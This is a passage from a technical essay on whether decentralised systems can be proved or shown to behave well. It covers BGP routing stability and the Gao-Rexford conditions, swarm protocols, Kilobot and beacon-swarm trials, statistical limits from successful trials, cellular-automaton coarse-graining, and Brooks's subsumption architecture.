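The other ways to lose the guarantee involve the agents and links rather than the arithmetic. If the link between B and C fails after the first step, A and B settle on 4 degrees while C stays at 16. If C's reading sticks at 20, A and B also converge to 20, so the group agrees on a faulty value. If A also sticks, at 0, B settles at 10 and the group never agrees.

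The links between agents may change over time, within limits. The usual condition, stated in *Distributed Learning of Average Belief Over Networks Using Sequential Observations* (2018), is that for some number r, the links that appear during each successive block of r steps must together connect the whole group. Even when this condition holds, convergence can be very slow. According to *Convergence Speed in Distributed Consensus and Control*, the worst-case time for a common version of the rule on changing networks grows faster than any polynomial in the number of agents, but a different rule, based on balancing loads between neighbours, avoids this.

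Staying in contact is the hard part for mobile robots. A swarm could agree on a heading by averaging, but the proof that this works assumes the robots are in contact often enough, and the alpha algorithm could not ensure that even for three robots on a small grid.

### Internet routes that never settle

The Internet is a much larger system with no controller. *20 Years of Inferring Inter-domain Routing Policies* (Kastanakis, Giotsas and colleagues, 2023) counts 75,160 separately run networks joined by 494,508 links. These networks find routes to each other with the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each network learns which routes its neighbours are using, picks the one it ranks highest, and announces its choice to neighbours. A route is a list of the networks that traffic will pass through, and a network discards any route that already includes itself.

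If every network picked the shortest route, the choices would always settle. But BGP lets each operator rank routes as it likes, because a longer route may be cheaper or may avoid a competitor. Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002), in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, constructed a small example, the *bad gadget*, in which such rankings conflict for ever. Four networks want to reach the same destination, and rank their routes as follows:

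- Network 1 prefers to go through 3, and otherwise uses its direct link.
- Network 2 prefers to go through 1, and otherwise uses its direct link.
- Network 3 prefers to go through 4 and then 2, and otherwise uses its direct link.
- Network 4 has no direct link. It prefers to go through 2, and otherwise goes through 3.

In each case the last network named must be using its own direct link, or the route is not on offer.

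Suppose network 1 is going through 3, 4 is going through 2, and both 2 and 3 are using their direct links. Network 3 can now use its favourite route, through 4 and 2, so it switches. That removes the route 1 was using, so 1 falls back on its direct link, and 2 switches to going through 1. Network 4 can no longer go through 2, so 3 loses its favourite route and returns to its direct link. Network 1 then goes back through 3, 2 returns to its direct link, and 4 goes back through 2, which puts all four networks back on the routes they started with.

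No stable arrangement exists, so different timing would not help. Network 1 gets its first choice, an indirect route, only while network 3 uses its own direct link. Network 3 depends on network 2 in the same way, and network 2 on network 1. (Network 4 only relays, and *Neighbor-Specific BGP* (2009) gives a version without it.) In a stable arrangement, each of the three would therefore use its direct link exactly when the next one did not. Direct and indirect routes would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of networks.

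Griffin and colleagues call a circular conflict of this kind a *dispute wheel*. They proved that if the rankings contain no dispute wheel, exactly one stable arrangement exists and a simplified model of BGP always reaches it.

Small differences can decide whether a system can settle. If network 4 ranked its two routes the other way round, a stable arrangement would exist, though the networks might switch back and forth for an arbitrarily long time before reaching it. A stable arrangement would also exist if network 4 had a direct link and ranked it first, but if that link failed, the system would become the bad gadget again. Such a system could run smoothly for years without its operator discovering this weakness.

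Checking the rankings in advance is impractical. Griffin and colleagues proved that deciding whether a stable arrangement exists is NP-complete, so computer scientists generally believe that no method can do it quickly in every case. Operators also treat their rankings as trade secrets, so nobody has the data to check.

### The Gao and Rexford conditions

Gao and Rexford (2001), in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination*, took the other approach and restricted the rankings. They started from the contracts that networks already had with each other. A customer pays a provider to carry its traffic to the rest of the Internet. Two peers carry traffic between their respective customers free of charge. Given these relationships, three conditions guarantee stability:

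- A network announces routes learned from customers to everyone, but announces routes learned from peers or providers only to its customers.
- No network is its own provider, even indirectly through a chain of other providers.
- Every network ranks routes through customers above routes through peers or providers.

Within each class, operators may rank routes however they like and need not disclose their rankings. The conditions also suit their interests, since an operator does not pay a customer to carry traffic and has no reason to carry other people's traffic for free.

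The conditions rule out a ring like the one in the bad gadget. Suppose the destination is a customer of networks 1, 2 and 3, so each network's direct link is a customer route. Each network prefers going through the next network on the ring to using its direct link, but the third condition allows this only if the next network is also its customer. Network 3 would then be a customer of 1, 2 of 3, and 1 of 2. This would make network 1 its own indirect provider, which the second condition forbids.

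The general proof works through the hierarchy twice. In the first pass, from the bottom up, each network picks its best customer route, if it has one. This choice is final because customers with customer routes of their own have already settled, and those without have nothing to announce upwards. In the second pass, from the top down, each remaining network picks a route through a provider or peer. This choice is final too, because its providers have already settled and its peers announce only their customer routes, which settled in the first pass.

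Only the proof uses this order. In operation, the networks can update in any order, as long as each keeps updating, and they reach the same stable arrangement from any starting point. They still do so after any networks or links fail, a protection that was missing when network 4 depended on its direct link.

The theorem does not limit how long routers take to settle, however, and they can misdirect traffic in the meantime. *The Effects of iBGP Convergence* (2025) measured this for BGP among the routers inside a single network and found that faults after one routing event could last several minutes in extreme cases.

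Gao and Rexford also proved a looser version, in which a network may rank peer routes equally with customer routes. This version requires the hierarchy of customers and providers to have no cycles even when each group of linked peers is treated as a single network.

### How far real networks follow the conditions

Nobody enforces these conditions. Kastanakis and colleagues obtained actual preference values from ten networks that let outsiders query their routing tables. On average, 83% of the routes fitted the expected order, with networks ranging from 39% to 99%. A 2003 study by Wang and Gao had found an average above 99%. Between the two studies, peer links grew from 19% of all links to 69%, and Kastanakis and colleagues suggest that newer peering strategies explain much of the change.

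The drop is real, but it overstates the threat to stability because the test was stricter than the third condition. The test required customer routes to rank above peer routes and peer routes above provider routes, whereas the condition requires only that customer routes come first. Swisscom scored 44%, mainly because it gives peers and providers the same preference, which the condition allows. Comcast gives customers and peers the same preference, which breaks the condition, though the looser version permits it if the peer groups form no cycle. Ten networks are also a very small sample of 75,000.

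Measurements of the paths that traffic takes support the same conclusion. For *Investigating Interdomain Routing Policies in the Wild* (2015), Anwar, Niaz and colleagues traced 28,051 paths to servers of 14 large content providers. They found that 64.7% of routing decisions matched the standard model and 34.3% did not. But their model also assumed that networks choose the shortest of their equally preferred routes, which stability does not require. Networks chose a route that was neither the cheapest type nor the shortest in only 8.3% of decisions. Some apparent departures may also come from the model's simplicity. Kirci, Torsiello and Vanbever argued in 2024 that its greatest weakness is a lack of detail, and extended it to include the routers and policies inside each network.

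A network that departs from the conditions can still be stable, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and many rankings that violate them contain no dispute wheel. But the proof no longer applies to such a network, so its operators are relying on experience when they expect the routes to settle.

### Programs that agree on what happened

BGP's rules came before the theory. Computer scientists have since tried designing the global behaviour first and deriving the local rules from it. Furbach, Clorius and colleagues do this for groups of programs that cooperate without a central server in *Compositional Design, Implementation, and Verification of Swarms (Technical Report)* (2026). They call each program a machine and the group a swarm, though the machines may control different equipment, such as doors and forklifts, rather than identical robots.

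Each machine keeps its own log of events. When it acts, it adds an event to the log, and the event spreads to the other machines whenever they have a connection. A machine can keep working offline, so it may act on out-of-date information. The designer writes a *swarm protocol*, which lists the roles and the order in which events should happen, and software uses it to work out what a machine in each role must do.

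In their warehouse example, a transport vehicle requests a part, a forklift delivers it, and the vehicle confirms the pickup. Between requests, the door may close for the night. If two forklifts answer the same request before either learns of the other, the log will contain two deliveries. All the machines order events the same way, usually by timestamp, so they all count the first delivery and ignore the second.

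The guarantee is called *eventual fidelity*. Once every event has reached every machine, all the machines agree on which events count, and those events form a valid run of the protocol. This holds for any number of machines in each role. It requires the protocol to be *well-formed*, which involves three conditions:

- *Confusion-freeness*: only one role can produce each type of event, and an event of that type at a given point always leads to the same next stage.
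- *Causal consistency*: each role receives the events it produces itself and those that come immediately before them.
- *Determinacy*: each role affected by a choice receives the events that settle it. Similar rules cover loops and points where parallel activities join.

Determinacy can require a machine to track events that seem unrelated to its task. When the warehouse supplies a factory, the robot that assembles cars must receive a signal when the warehouse door closes, because if the door closes before the first request, there will be no part and no car.

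Even so, a late event could mislead some machines. Suppose two vehicles, T1 and T2, have both received a request and a delivery. T1 confirms the pick-up and requests another part. T2, which has not yet received those events, also confirms the first pick-up. In the merged log, T2's confirmation comes after the second request. The door receives requests and confirmations but not deliveries, so it would treat the second request as complete while the forklift was still waiting to deliver. To prevent this, Furbach and colleagues attach to each event a pointer to the latest event that changed the course of the protocol. T2's confirmation points to the first request rather than the second, so all the machines ignore the confirmation.

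The machines agree on a record, but this agreement cannot undo what has happened on the warehouse floor. If two forklifts each deliver a part, every machine will eventually ignore the second delivery in its log, but somebody still has to move the second part. Eventual fidelity is therefore a poor substitute for a safety property such as "no two forklifts enter the same aisle".

The main advance of the 2026 work is that designers can write and check protocols separately, then join them through shared roles, such as the transport vehicle that links the warehouse to the factory. The software adapts the existing machines, and Furbach and colleagues proved that the combined swarm has eventual fidelity to the combined protocol. Their method decides which events each role must receive by examining the separate protocols, without building the combined one, which can be exponentially larger. For combinations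 with about 100,000 transitions, it took about a hundredth of a second, compared with ten seconds for a method that builds the combined protocol. The faster method results in somewhat more communication than necessary. In tests on randomly generated protocols, each role had to receive 29.9% of event types on average, compared with a minimum of 22.4%.

Machines can follow a combined protocol faithfully even when that protocol is useless. The warehouse alone can handle requests indefinitely, but the example factory builds one car, so the combination stops after one part. If the factory's protocol listed the confirmation before the request, the two protocols' first steps would never match, and the combined swarm could only close the door. Designers can detect such losses by checking which steps remain in the combined protocol. For now, protocols can also be combined only if none of them has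 parallel activity of its own.

### The price of a guarantee

A designer who wants these proofs has to give up rules that might work better. An Internet operator who follows the strict preference condition cannot relieve a crowded customer link by ranking a peer's route above the customer's. The looser version allows some of this, but its safety depends on contracts between other companies, which no operator can see. Gao and Rexford proposed a public register listing only who is whose provider or peer, so that a computer could quickly search for cycles. Routing would remain decentralised, but keeping it provably stable would depend on a central record and on companies' willingness to keep that record accurate.

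A single participant that breaks the conditions can also remove the guarantee for everyone else. Gao and Rexford describe three networks in a ring, each with a direct link to the destination. Networks 1 and 2 follow all the conditions. Network 3 breaks one by preferring a route through its provider over one through its customer, and this is enough to keep all three switching routes for ever. The operators of networks 1 and 2 cannot restore the guarantee by following the conditions more carefully.

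The departure may be accidental. *Astragalus* (2026), which presents a tool for repairing network configurations, analyses an incident called "Route Flips". A wrongly set tag led one device to advertise a route back into a network that the route had already crossed. A second device ranked the returned route above the one it was using, switched to it and withdrew an earlier announcement. The returned route then disappeared, the device switched back to its old route, and the cycle could begin again.

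Software can catch some departures from the protocol before they do harm. The toolkit that Furbach and colleagues extended compares each machine's code with the behaviour derived from the protocol, and can reject a machine that does not match. This works when one organisation controls what joins the swarm. On the Internet, each operator configures its own network, so nobody is in a position to reject machines that do not match.

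## Evidence from simulation and trials with real robots

A proof about local rules covers only robots that behave as the proof assumes. Real robots have noisy sensors, uneven motors and failing batteries, and nobody can list in advance every way they will depart from the assumptions. Trials with real robots include these departures whether or not the designer thought of them, but even many trials sample only a few of the runs that could occur.

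### A proved algorithm on 1,024 robots

In 2014, Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal of Harvard University programmed 1,024 robots to arrange themselves into a shape given as a picture. Each robot, called a Kilobot, moves using two vibrating motors and exchanges infrared messages with others up to 10 centimetres away, about three robot widths. It can estimate how far away a neighbour is, but not in which direction.

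All the robots run the same program and carry the same picture. They start packed together, and a person places four specially programmed "seed" robots beside them to mark where the shape should begin. The rules are then as follows:

- Robots on the outside of the pack set off a few at a time and follow its edge round to the seeds.
- A moving robot works out its coordinates from its distances to at least three stationary robots that already know theirs and do not stand in a line.
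- Inside the shape, the robot keeps following the edge of those already there. It stops for good when it is about to leave the shape, or when it reaches a stationary robot that is the same number of message relays from the seeds. Later arrivals can then use it as a reference point.

The team proved that these rules correctly form any shape without holes, subject to some restrictions. But such mathematical models describe idealised robots, and over many hours a thousand real ones did things the models left out. Motors seized, and a robot stuck on the edge of the pack blocked every robot behind it. Robots also pushed one another, and one that had moved after working out its coordinates gave later arrivals a false reference point. This error could spread through the shape. The team found that such faults could stop the algorithm completely.

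Rare faults matter more in a large swarm. If each robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a certain fault during a run, the fault will occur in about 1% of runs with ten robots and about 64% of runs with 1,024.

The team's main remedy was to have robots check on each other. A Kilobot has no sensor that detects when it is stuck or has been pushed, but either fault changes its distances from its neighbours in a recognisable way. A stuck robot can then restart its motors or signal others to go round it, and a pushed robot can recalculate its position. The program also specified only the outline of the shape and let the robots pack inside it in different ways, so small position errors did less damage.

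With these additions, the full swarm formed two shapes, each in about 12 hours, and smaller groups completed 11 further trials. No trial needed human intervention, although some of the shapes were slightly warped. The trials also produced behaviour that idealised models do not predict. Queues formed behind slow robots, and passing robots bumped into the waiting pack, leaving sharp corners that caused more collisions.

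Another way to deal with a fault is to design an algorithm that doesn't rely on the assumption the fault would break. Chin, Meng and colleagues (2026), at Amazon Robotics, proved the correctness of an assembly algorithm in which robots never need to know their positions, so a push can't leave a robot relying on wrong coordinates.

### Partly failed robots and larger swarms

Winfield, Harper and Nembrini had predicted on paper that a robot with failed motors and a working radio would hold a swarm back. In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield tested a similar case with ten real robots that used a modified version of the alpha algorithm to move together towards an infrared beacon.

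Each of these robots senses only whether the beacon's light reaches it, not where the beacon is, and robots at the front shade those behind. A robot in the light keeps slightly further from its neighbours than one in the shade. A robot that has not had to avoid another robot for 2.5 seconds turns towards the centre of the swarm. These rules make the swarm drift towards the beacon, but only if it has at least five robots.

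Bjerknes and Winfield disabled one or two robots and timed how long the rest took to get clear of them, with ten runs for each case.

| Fault | Average time to get clear |
|---|---|
| None (time to travel the same distance) | 328 s |
| One robot completely dead | 387 s |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s |
| One robot with failed motors only | 879 s |
| Two robots with failed motors only | 1,279 s, in the six runs that succeeded |

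As predicted, a robot with failed motors delayed the swarm far more than one that had failed completely, because it still flashed its infrared signal. When two robots had failed motors, the swarm did not reach the beacon in four of the ten runs.

Bjerknes and Winfield's reliability model predicts that adding robots makes this swarm less reliable, even though it provides spares. A larger swarm has further to travel to leave a failed robot behind, because its width grows with the square root of the number of robots, N. It also moves more slowly, as its speed is proportional to 1/√N. The time to get clear is therefore proportional to N. Ten robots took 879 seconds, so N robots should take about 87.9 × N seconds. The model assumes that the swarm recovers if no more than 10% of its robots fail in that time, and that each robot runs for eight hours on average before failing.

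Ten robots need about 15 minutes to get clear. Each has a 3% chance of failing in that time, so 0.3 failures are expected. The swarm can tolerate one, and its reliability is about 97%. Forty robots need 59 minutes, and each has an 11.5% chance of failing in that time, so 4.6 failures are expected. The swarm can tolerate only four, and its reliability falls to about 50%. Making the swarm four times as large multiplies the expected failures by about 15 but the tolerable failures by only four.

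The largest swarm with 90% reliability grows from 20 robots to 70 if the robots run for an average of 24 hours before failing, rather than eight.

These figures are rough because the 10% tolerance comes from trials with only ten robots, the eight-hour average comes from other makes of robot, and in the model every failure is of the worst kind. Swarms in which each robot can do the job alone would be less vulnerable. But one real case is enough to disprove the common assumption that swarms are robust by default.

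Bjerknes and Winfield conclude that large swarms need something like an immune system, in which robots detect and respond to faulty companions. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) proposes acting earlier, since many faults develop gradually. In almost all the cases tested, fixing robots before they failed worked at least as well as waiting for a failure.

### What a run of successes supports

Trials that end in failure show the designer what to fix. Trials that all succeed are harder to interpret, because a system that fails rarely can easily get through them by luck. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. We can ask how large p could be before such a run of luck becomes implausible, taking 5% as the limit:

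(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this formula, for n above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. It gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, which means that if the true rate were 3/n or more, a record this good would occur at most about 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n.

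If a swarm that moves stock around a warehouse completes 300 trials without blocking the fire exit, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. A customer who runs the swarm ten times a day cannot rule out a blocked exit every ten days on average. Supporting a limit of one in 10,000 would take 30,000 successful trials, or more than eight years at the same rate. If one of the 300 trials had failed, the limit would have been about 1.6%.

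The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that nothing relevant changes between trials or afterwards. Three hundred runs from the same starting positions may amount to far fewer independent trials. If the designer alters the program after a failure, the earlier successes don't count towards the new program's total. Adding robots also breaks the second assumption, as Bjerknes and Winfield's model illustrates. So does distribution shift, when a trained component meets situations unlike those in its tests.

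Simulation makes it practical to run thousands of trials, but the resulting limit applies to the simulated swarm. Whether it also applies to the real swarm depends on how closely the two match.

### Checking one swarm at several levels

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, studied one swarm with a formal model, two simulators and real robots, and compared the results to test whether they agreed. They call this a *corroborative* approach.

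The swarm works in a public cloakroom. Five robots wander at random in a room 3.7 metres square, looking for three carriers, the platforms that hold people's belongings. A robot that finds a carrier lifts it and takes it to a strip along one wall. The swarm has to satisfy three requirements:

- No robot ever enters the "red zone" around the fire exit, which measures 85 by 185 centimetres.
- No more than one robot at a time enters the "amber zone", a margin 50 centimetres wide around the red zone.
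- Fewer than 10% of the robots are stationary outside the delivery strip at any time, where stationary means not having moved for over ten seconds. With five robots, this allows none, since one robot is 20% of the swarm.

The simpler simulator ran 1,000 trials of 200 seconds each, with simplified physics and perfect object recognition. The more detailed one ran ten trials with friction, realistic collisions and noise, using the same code as the real robots. Five trials with real robots followed, which covered only the fire-exit requirements and used cameras to track the robots' positions.

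Abeywickrama and colleagues built their formal model in PRISM, the probabilistic model checker that Konur and colleagues had applied to foraging robots. The model describes the swarm using six states, such as searching, picking up a carrier and avoiding an obstacle while searching. The researchers took the model's probabilities from the simulation data and specified about 55 properties for PRISM to check.

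Every level agreed that the swarm violates the fire-exit requirement, but they disagreed about how often.

| Average time during a 200-second trial | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

The simpler simulation gave an even lower figure. In the formal model built from its data, a robot spent 14 of the 200 time steps in the red zone, compared with 46 when the data came from the detailed simulation. Each step towards realism made the swarm look more dangerous, and a designer with only the simplest simulator would have underestimated the problem about fivefold. Abeywickrama and colleagues had expected differences, since the robots move at random and small inaccuracies build up over a trial. They could not run enough real trials to determine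 how much of the gap was due to chance.

The four methods' agreement on the violation is weaker evidence than it seems. The formal model takes its probabilities from the simulators, so it would reproduce their errors. The violation was also foreseeable, because the robots wandered at random and had no information about where the fire exit was.

The comparison was more useful for finding problems nobody had been looking for. PRISM showed that robots in the simpler simulation spent more time avoiding things than working, so they could end up avoiding one another indefinitely. The verification engineers also noticed that this simulation had no separate state for dropping off a carrier, and the designers added one.

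Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest placing a radio beacon at the fire exit and programming the robots to keep away from it. Showing that this works would take far more evidence than showing that the original design failed, because one violation is enough to show failure. Five successful trials with real robots would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 45% per trial. (This figure comes from the exact equation, since the approximation 3/n is inaccurate for so few trials.) A thousand successful simulations would give a limit of 0.3%, but only for the failure rate in simulation, and the simulator has so far underestimated the danger.

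### Systems that nobody can predict without running them

Simulation may be the only way to predict some systems, even in principle. A system is *computationally irreducible* if finding its state after a million steps takes as much computation as working through every step. Stephen Wolfram, who introduced the term, argued that such systems are common in nature and that this is why complex systems are so hard to predict.

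His main examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and all the cells update at once. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and its two neighbours' colours. Three cells can have eight colour patterns, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Some produce patterns that look random. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, which makes it irreducible.

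Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether such systems might still be predictable in less detail. They used *coarse-graining*, which divides the row into blocks of N cells and summarises each block as a single larger cell. This succeeds if the larger cells follow a rule of their own. For every starting row, running the original rule for N steps and then summarising must give exactly the same result as summarising first and running the new rule for one step.

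In the cellular automaton called rule 146, for example, a cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if exactly one neighbour is black and the other two cells are white. The resulting pattern looks random. But if we group the cells into blocks of three and call a block black only when all three cells are black, the blocks follow rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. Every run of black blocks loses one block from each end at each step, so we can work out that a run of 20 will disappear after ten steps of rule 128, or 30 of rule 146, without running either rule. Changing one cell in a mixed block can alter the fine pattern over an ever-growing area, but the forecast for the black blocks is the same as long as that block stays mixed.

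Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules. We learn very little from some of these. For example, the one that turns rule 110 into a predictable rule amounts to the fact that the sequence white, black, white, black, white can occur only in the starting row. Rule 146 is the most informative example, but nobody has proved that it is irreducible.

A longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, argues that almost every such cellular automaton has a coarse-graining at a large enough scale. It also gives an example closer to robotics, rule 184, in which a black cell acts as a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. The coarse version groups the cells into blocks of two and grades each block as empty, half full or full. It tracks traffic jams without recording the exact position of every car.

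Finding a useful coarse-graining still takes a search, because no known method produces one directly from the rule. Song and Grochow (2020) developed a faster search in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* and extended it from blocks of four cells to seven. They found 56 new coarse-grainings between pairs of the 256 rules, all with blocks of five or six. The claim about large scales also allows coarse versions with more than two colours, so these results do not count against it.

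These results are somewhat encouraging for swarm designers, because a designer who cannot predict where each robot will be may still be able to predict how crowded each part of the floor will become. Israeli and Goldenfeld's summaries are exact, but a swarm of noisy robots usually allows only an approximation, and the designer has to find out when it holds.

### Equations for the swarm as a whole

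Niu and Notomista (2026), in *PDE-Constrained MPC of Motility-Induced Phase Separation in Robotic Swarms*, modelled vibrating robots that slow down when they collide and so tend to form clusters. They compared three models of decreasing detail. The first tracks how many robots are at each place and facing each direction, the second tracks the density of robots and their average direction of movement, and the third tracks only the density.

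The density model ignores which way the robots face, so its short-term forecasts can be badly wrong. Two swarms spread identically over a floor will soon be in different places if one faces the door and the other faces away from it. The model becomes valid once the robots have had time to turn at random and lose their original headings. If D is the rate of random turning and v is a robot's unobstructed speed, the model applies over times longer than 1/D and distances longer than v/D. For example, with D at 0.5 per second and v at 2 centimetres per second, it would apply beyond two seconds and four centimetres.

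Within those limits, it predicts when clusters will form. Robots move more slowly in a crowded area, and if the slowdown is strong enough, adding robots reduces the total flow out of the area, so it becomes more crowded still. If speed fell linearly from full speed on an empty floor to zero when the robots were tightly packed, any area more than half full would tend to become fuller. A designer can therefore predict clustering from how crowding affects one robot's speed, without predicting any robot's path.

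Equations that describe a swarm can mislead if they leave out the wrong detail. In *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025) modelled swarms choosing the best of several options, using equations for the share of robots supporting each one. Under one local rule, a robot copies the opinion of a random neighbour. Under another, based on honeybees choosing a nest, a robot that hears a conflicting opinion first becomes undecided, and only undecided robots adopt a neighbour's opinion. The equations predicted that stubborn robots or falsified messages would often leave the copying swarm deadlocked, while the honeybee rule would still produce a decision under a wide range of conditions.

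The basic equations matched only the general pattern of detailed simulations. They matched closely once Zakir and colleagues accounted for each robot alternating between examining the floor and broadcasting its opinion. The researchers then ran 24 experiments with 50 Kilobots, and the results closely followed the predicted trends. The small differences near full agreement probably came from robots getting stuck at the walls, which the equations do not represent. The equations also assume an infinitely large swarm, so they omit chance variation, which the researchers studied separately with random simulations.

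A designer can also build a controller around the equations, as *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* does. Its PhySwarm system models how density changes as robots travel towards goals, spread out from crowded areas and switch between tasks. A neural network on each robot adjusts the strength of these effects, and training penalises the network when the swarm's density departs from the equations. In simulated foraging, the swarm kept delivering food after some robots failed, though more slowly. The gap between predicted and actual density stayed limited in the reported tests, but it widened for a time when the swarm changed tasks or lost robots, which is when an operator would most want an accurate forecast.

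## Brooks's argument for freezing working layers and adding new ones

A designer who improves a robot's program normally has to start counting successful trials again. Rodney Brooks proposed avoiding this by building a simple controller, testing it until it works, and then *freezing* it, which means leaving its code unchanged while other parts change around it. The designer then adds each new ability as a further control layer.

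In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) described the design and tried it at MIT on a wheeled robot with twelve sonar sensors and two cameras. Other robot builders usually divided a controller into stages for sensing, modelling the surroundings, planning, carrying out the plan and driving the motors. A robot built this way cannot operate until every stage has been built, and changing one stage can force changes in its neighbours.

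Brooks divided the controller by behaviour instead. He listed eight levels of competence, from avoiding contact with objects (level 0) to reasoning about how objects behave (level 7), with one control layer for each. He called this a *subsumption architecture*, because a higher layer can subsume, or take over, the role of a lower one. By 1986 he had built levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2.

### Modules and wires

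Each layer consists of small modules. Each module is a *finite state machine*, which is always in one of a fixed list of states and moves between them by fixed rules. In each state, the module sends a message, stores a value, tests a condition to choose its next state, or waits for a message or for a set time to pass. None of Brooks's modules needed more than sixteen states.

Modules communicate only by sending messages along wires. They share no memory, run at their own pace and do not acknowledge what they receive. Each input holds only the latest message, so a new message overwrites any that the module has not yet read. Brooks reported that messages were lost quite often. This usually does little harm, because the sonars soon supply fresh readings.

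A higher layer can attach its own wires to a lower layer in two ways. With *inhibition*, a signal on the new wire blocks a module's output for a set time, and anything the module sends during that time is lost. With *suppression*, the signal blocks a module's usual input for a set time and replaces it, and the module acts on the replacement as if it had come from the usual source.

### Three layers on one robot

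Level 0 has six modules:

- *Sonar* discards invalid readings and turns the rest into a map of the obstacles around the robot.
- *Feelforce* treats each obstacle as if it pushed the robot away, with a force that falls with the square of the distance, and adds up the pushes.
- *Runaway* sends a command to move in the direction of the total push, if that push is large enough.
- *Turn* receives the command, rotates the robot on the spot and passes the command on.
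- *Forward* then drives the robot ahead.
- *Collide* sends Forward a halt signal whenever the map shows something directly in front.

The Turn module does not accept new commands until a movement is over, so the Runaway module cannot redirect the robot during a movement, though the Collide module can still stop it. With level 0 alone, the robot found an open space and stayed there until something approached. Two people could herd it through doorways and between rows of disk drives.

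Level 1 makes the robot wander. A module called Wander picks a random heading about every ten seconds. Another, Avoid, treats this heading as a pull, adds it to the push from Feelforce, and sends Turn a command to move in the resulting direction. That command suppresses any command from Runaway. The robot goes roughly where Wander pointed it, but steers round obstacles.

Level 2 gives the robot a destination. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, the Whenlook module inhibits wandering and starts a search for a corridor of free space. Brooks intended to use the cameras for this search, but the vision module was unfinished, so the robot used sonar. The Pathplan module then replaces Wander's random headings with a series of headings towards the chosen point, which it sends to Avoid. Pathplan stops when the robot's recorded movements add up to roughly the right distance and direction.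 It needs no information about obstacles because Avoid adjusts every heading it receives.

### The reliability argument

The case for expecting such a robot to be reliable can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Level 0 is a complete controller, and the designer debugs it thoroughly.
2. Nobody alters it afterwards.
3. It keeps running after the designer adds higher layers.
4. A higher layer can affect it only by actively sending signals that block or replace its messages.
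5. Therefore, if a higher layer fails to produce results in time, the messages from level 0 get through, and the robot still behaves sensibly, though less ably.

The designer can repeat the argument at each step, treating levels 0 and 1 together as the frozen base for level 2.

The conclusion covers only a higher layer that stops sending commands, and nothing in the premises protects the robot from one that keeps sending bad commands. If Avoid crashes, its commands stop and Runaway regains control of Turn. But if a mistake in Avoid makes it leave out the push from obstacles, it keeps sending bad commands, and each one displaces a good command from Runaway.

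Even after a crash, level 0 regains control only when the last suppression runs out. The sample wire in the 1986 paper sets the suppression of Turn's input at 20.0, without a unit. *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1985) sets the equivalent time in the simulated version at 1.5 seconds. Wander supplies a heading only every ten seconds, so a 1.5-second suppression lets Runaway respond to an approaching person for most of each interval. If the suppression lasted 20 seconds, every command from Avoid would renew it before it ended, and Runaway would never get a command through. Runaway did react on the physical robot while level 1 was running, so the sample figure was probably not the one in use.

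Brooks later removed this weakness. In *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* (1989), he made each suppression last only two 0.04-second clock ticks, so a higher layer has to keep sending messages to stay in control. If the higher layer crashes, the lower layer regains control within about 0.08 seconds.

The method also gives the designer a working robot as soon as level 0 is finished, so each later layer can be tested on a machine that already moves about safely. If the robot misbehaves only after gaining a new layer, the fault probably lies in that layer or in its connections to the old ones. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) reported that debugging had not been a great difficulty, but he thought this was because anyone could watch the robot and see what it was doing wrong, not because of the architecture.

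A fixed lower layer also gives the designer of the next layer more freedom. The control theorist John Doyle, writing in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), describes layered systems as containing deliberate constraints that "deconstrain". Pathplan, for example, can choose any heading because the layers below it always deal with obstacles.

### What the wiring preserves

The wire from Avoid to Turn casts some doubt on the premises. Adding level 1 leaves level 0's code unchanged, and Runaway keeps computing, but its commands don't reach Turn while Avoid suppresses them. During that time, Avoid, which is new code, has the job of moving the robot away from obstacles. However many trials level 0 has passed, they tested Runaway's commands, which the robot is no longer following. Brooks acknowledged that Avoid "implicitly subsumes the computations" of Runaway.

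Collide is better protected, because in the 1986 design neither level 1 nor level 2 interferes with its wire to Forward. It can halt the robot whichever layer chose the heading, so "the robot stops if something is directly ahead" remains true after both layers are added. "The robot moves away from whatever approaches it" remains true only if Avoid also does this correctly. If Avoid fails, the halt signal cannot help a robot that is already standing still while someone walks into it.

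The architecture itself does not protect Collide's wire, however. The level 2 that Brooks wrote for the 1985 simulation contained two modules that interfered with level 0's safety behaviour, neither of which appears in the 1986 design:

- *Grabber* stopped the robot before each planned journey by blocking the layers below. It inhibited Runaway for two seconds at a time, and Brooks noted that the robot could not avoid approaching objects during that period. A person walking at a normal pace covers nearly three metres in two seconds.
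- *Straighten* turned the robot to its final heading and inhibited Collide's halt signal for 2.5 seconds while it did so. The robot was only turning on the spot, so it could not run into anything, but Collide might have halted it each time an obstacle swept past the front.

Both decisions were reasonable and complied with the architecture. A designer who wants a safety behaviour to keep working must therefore check whether each wire added later interferes with it, or use a different architecture in which later layers cannot override the proven one.

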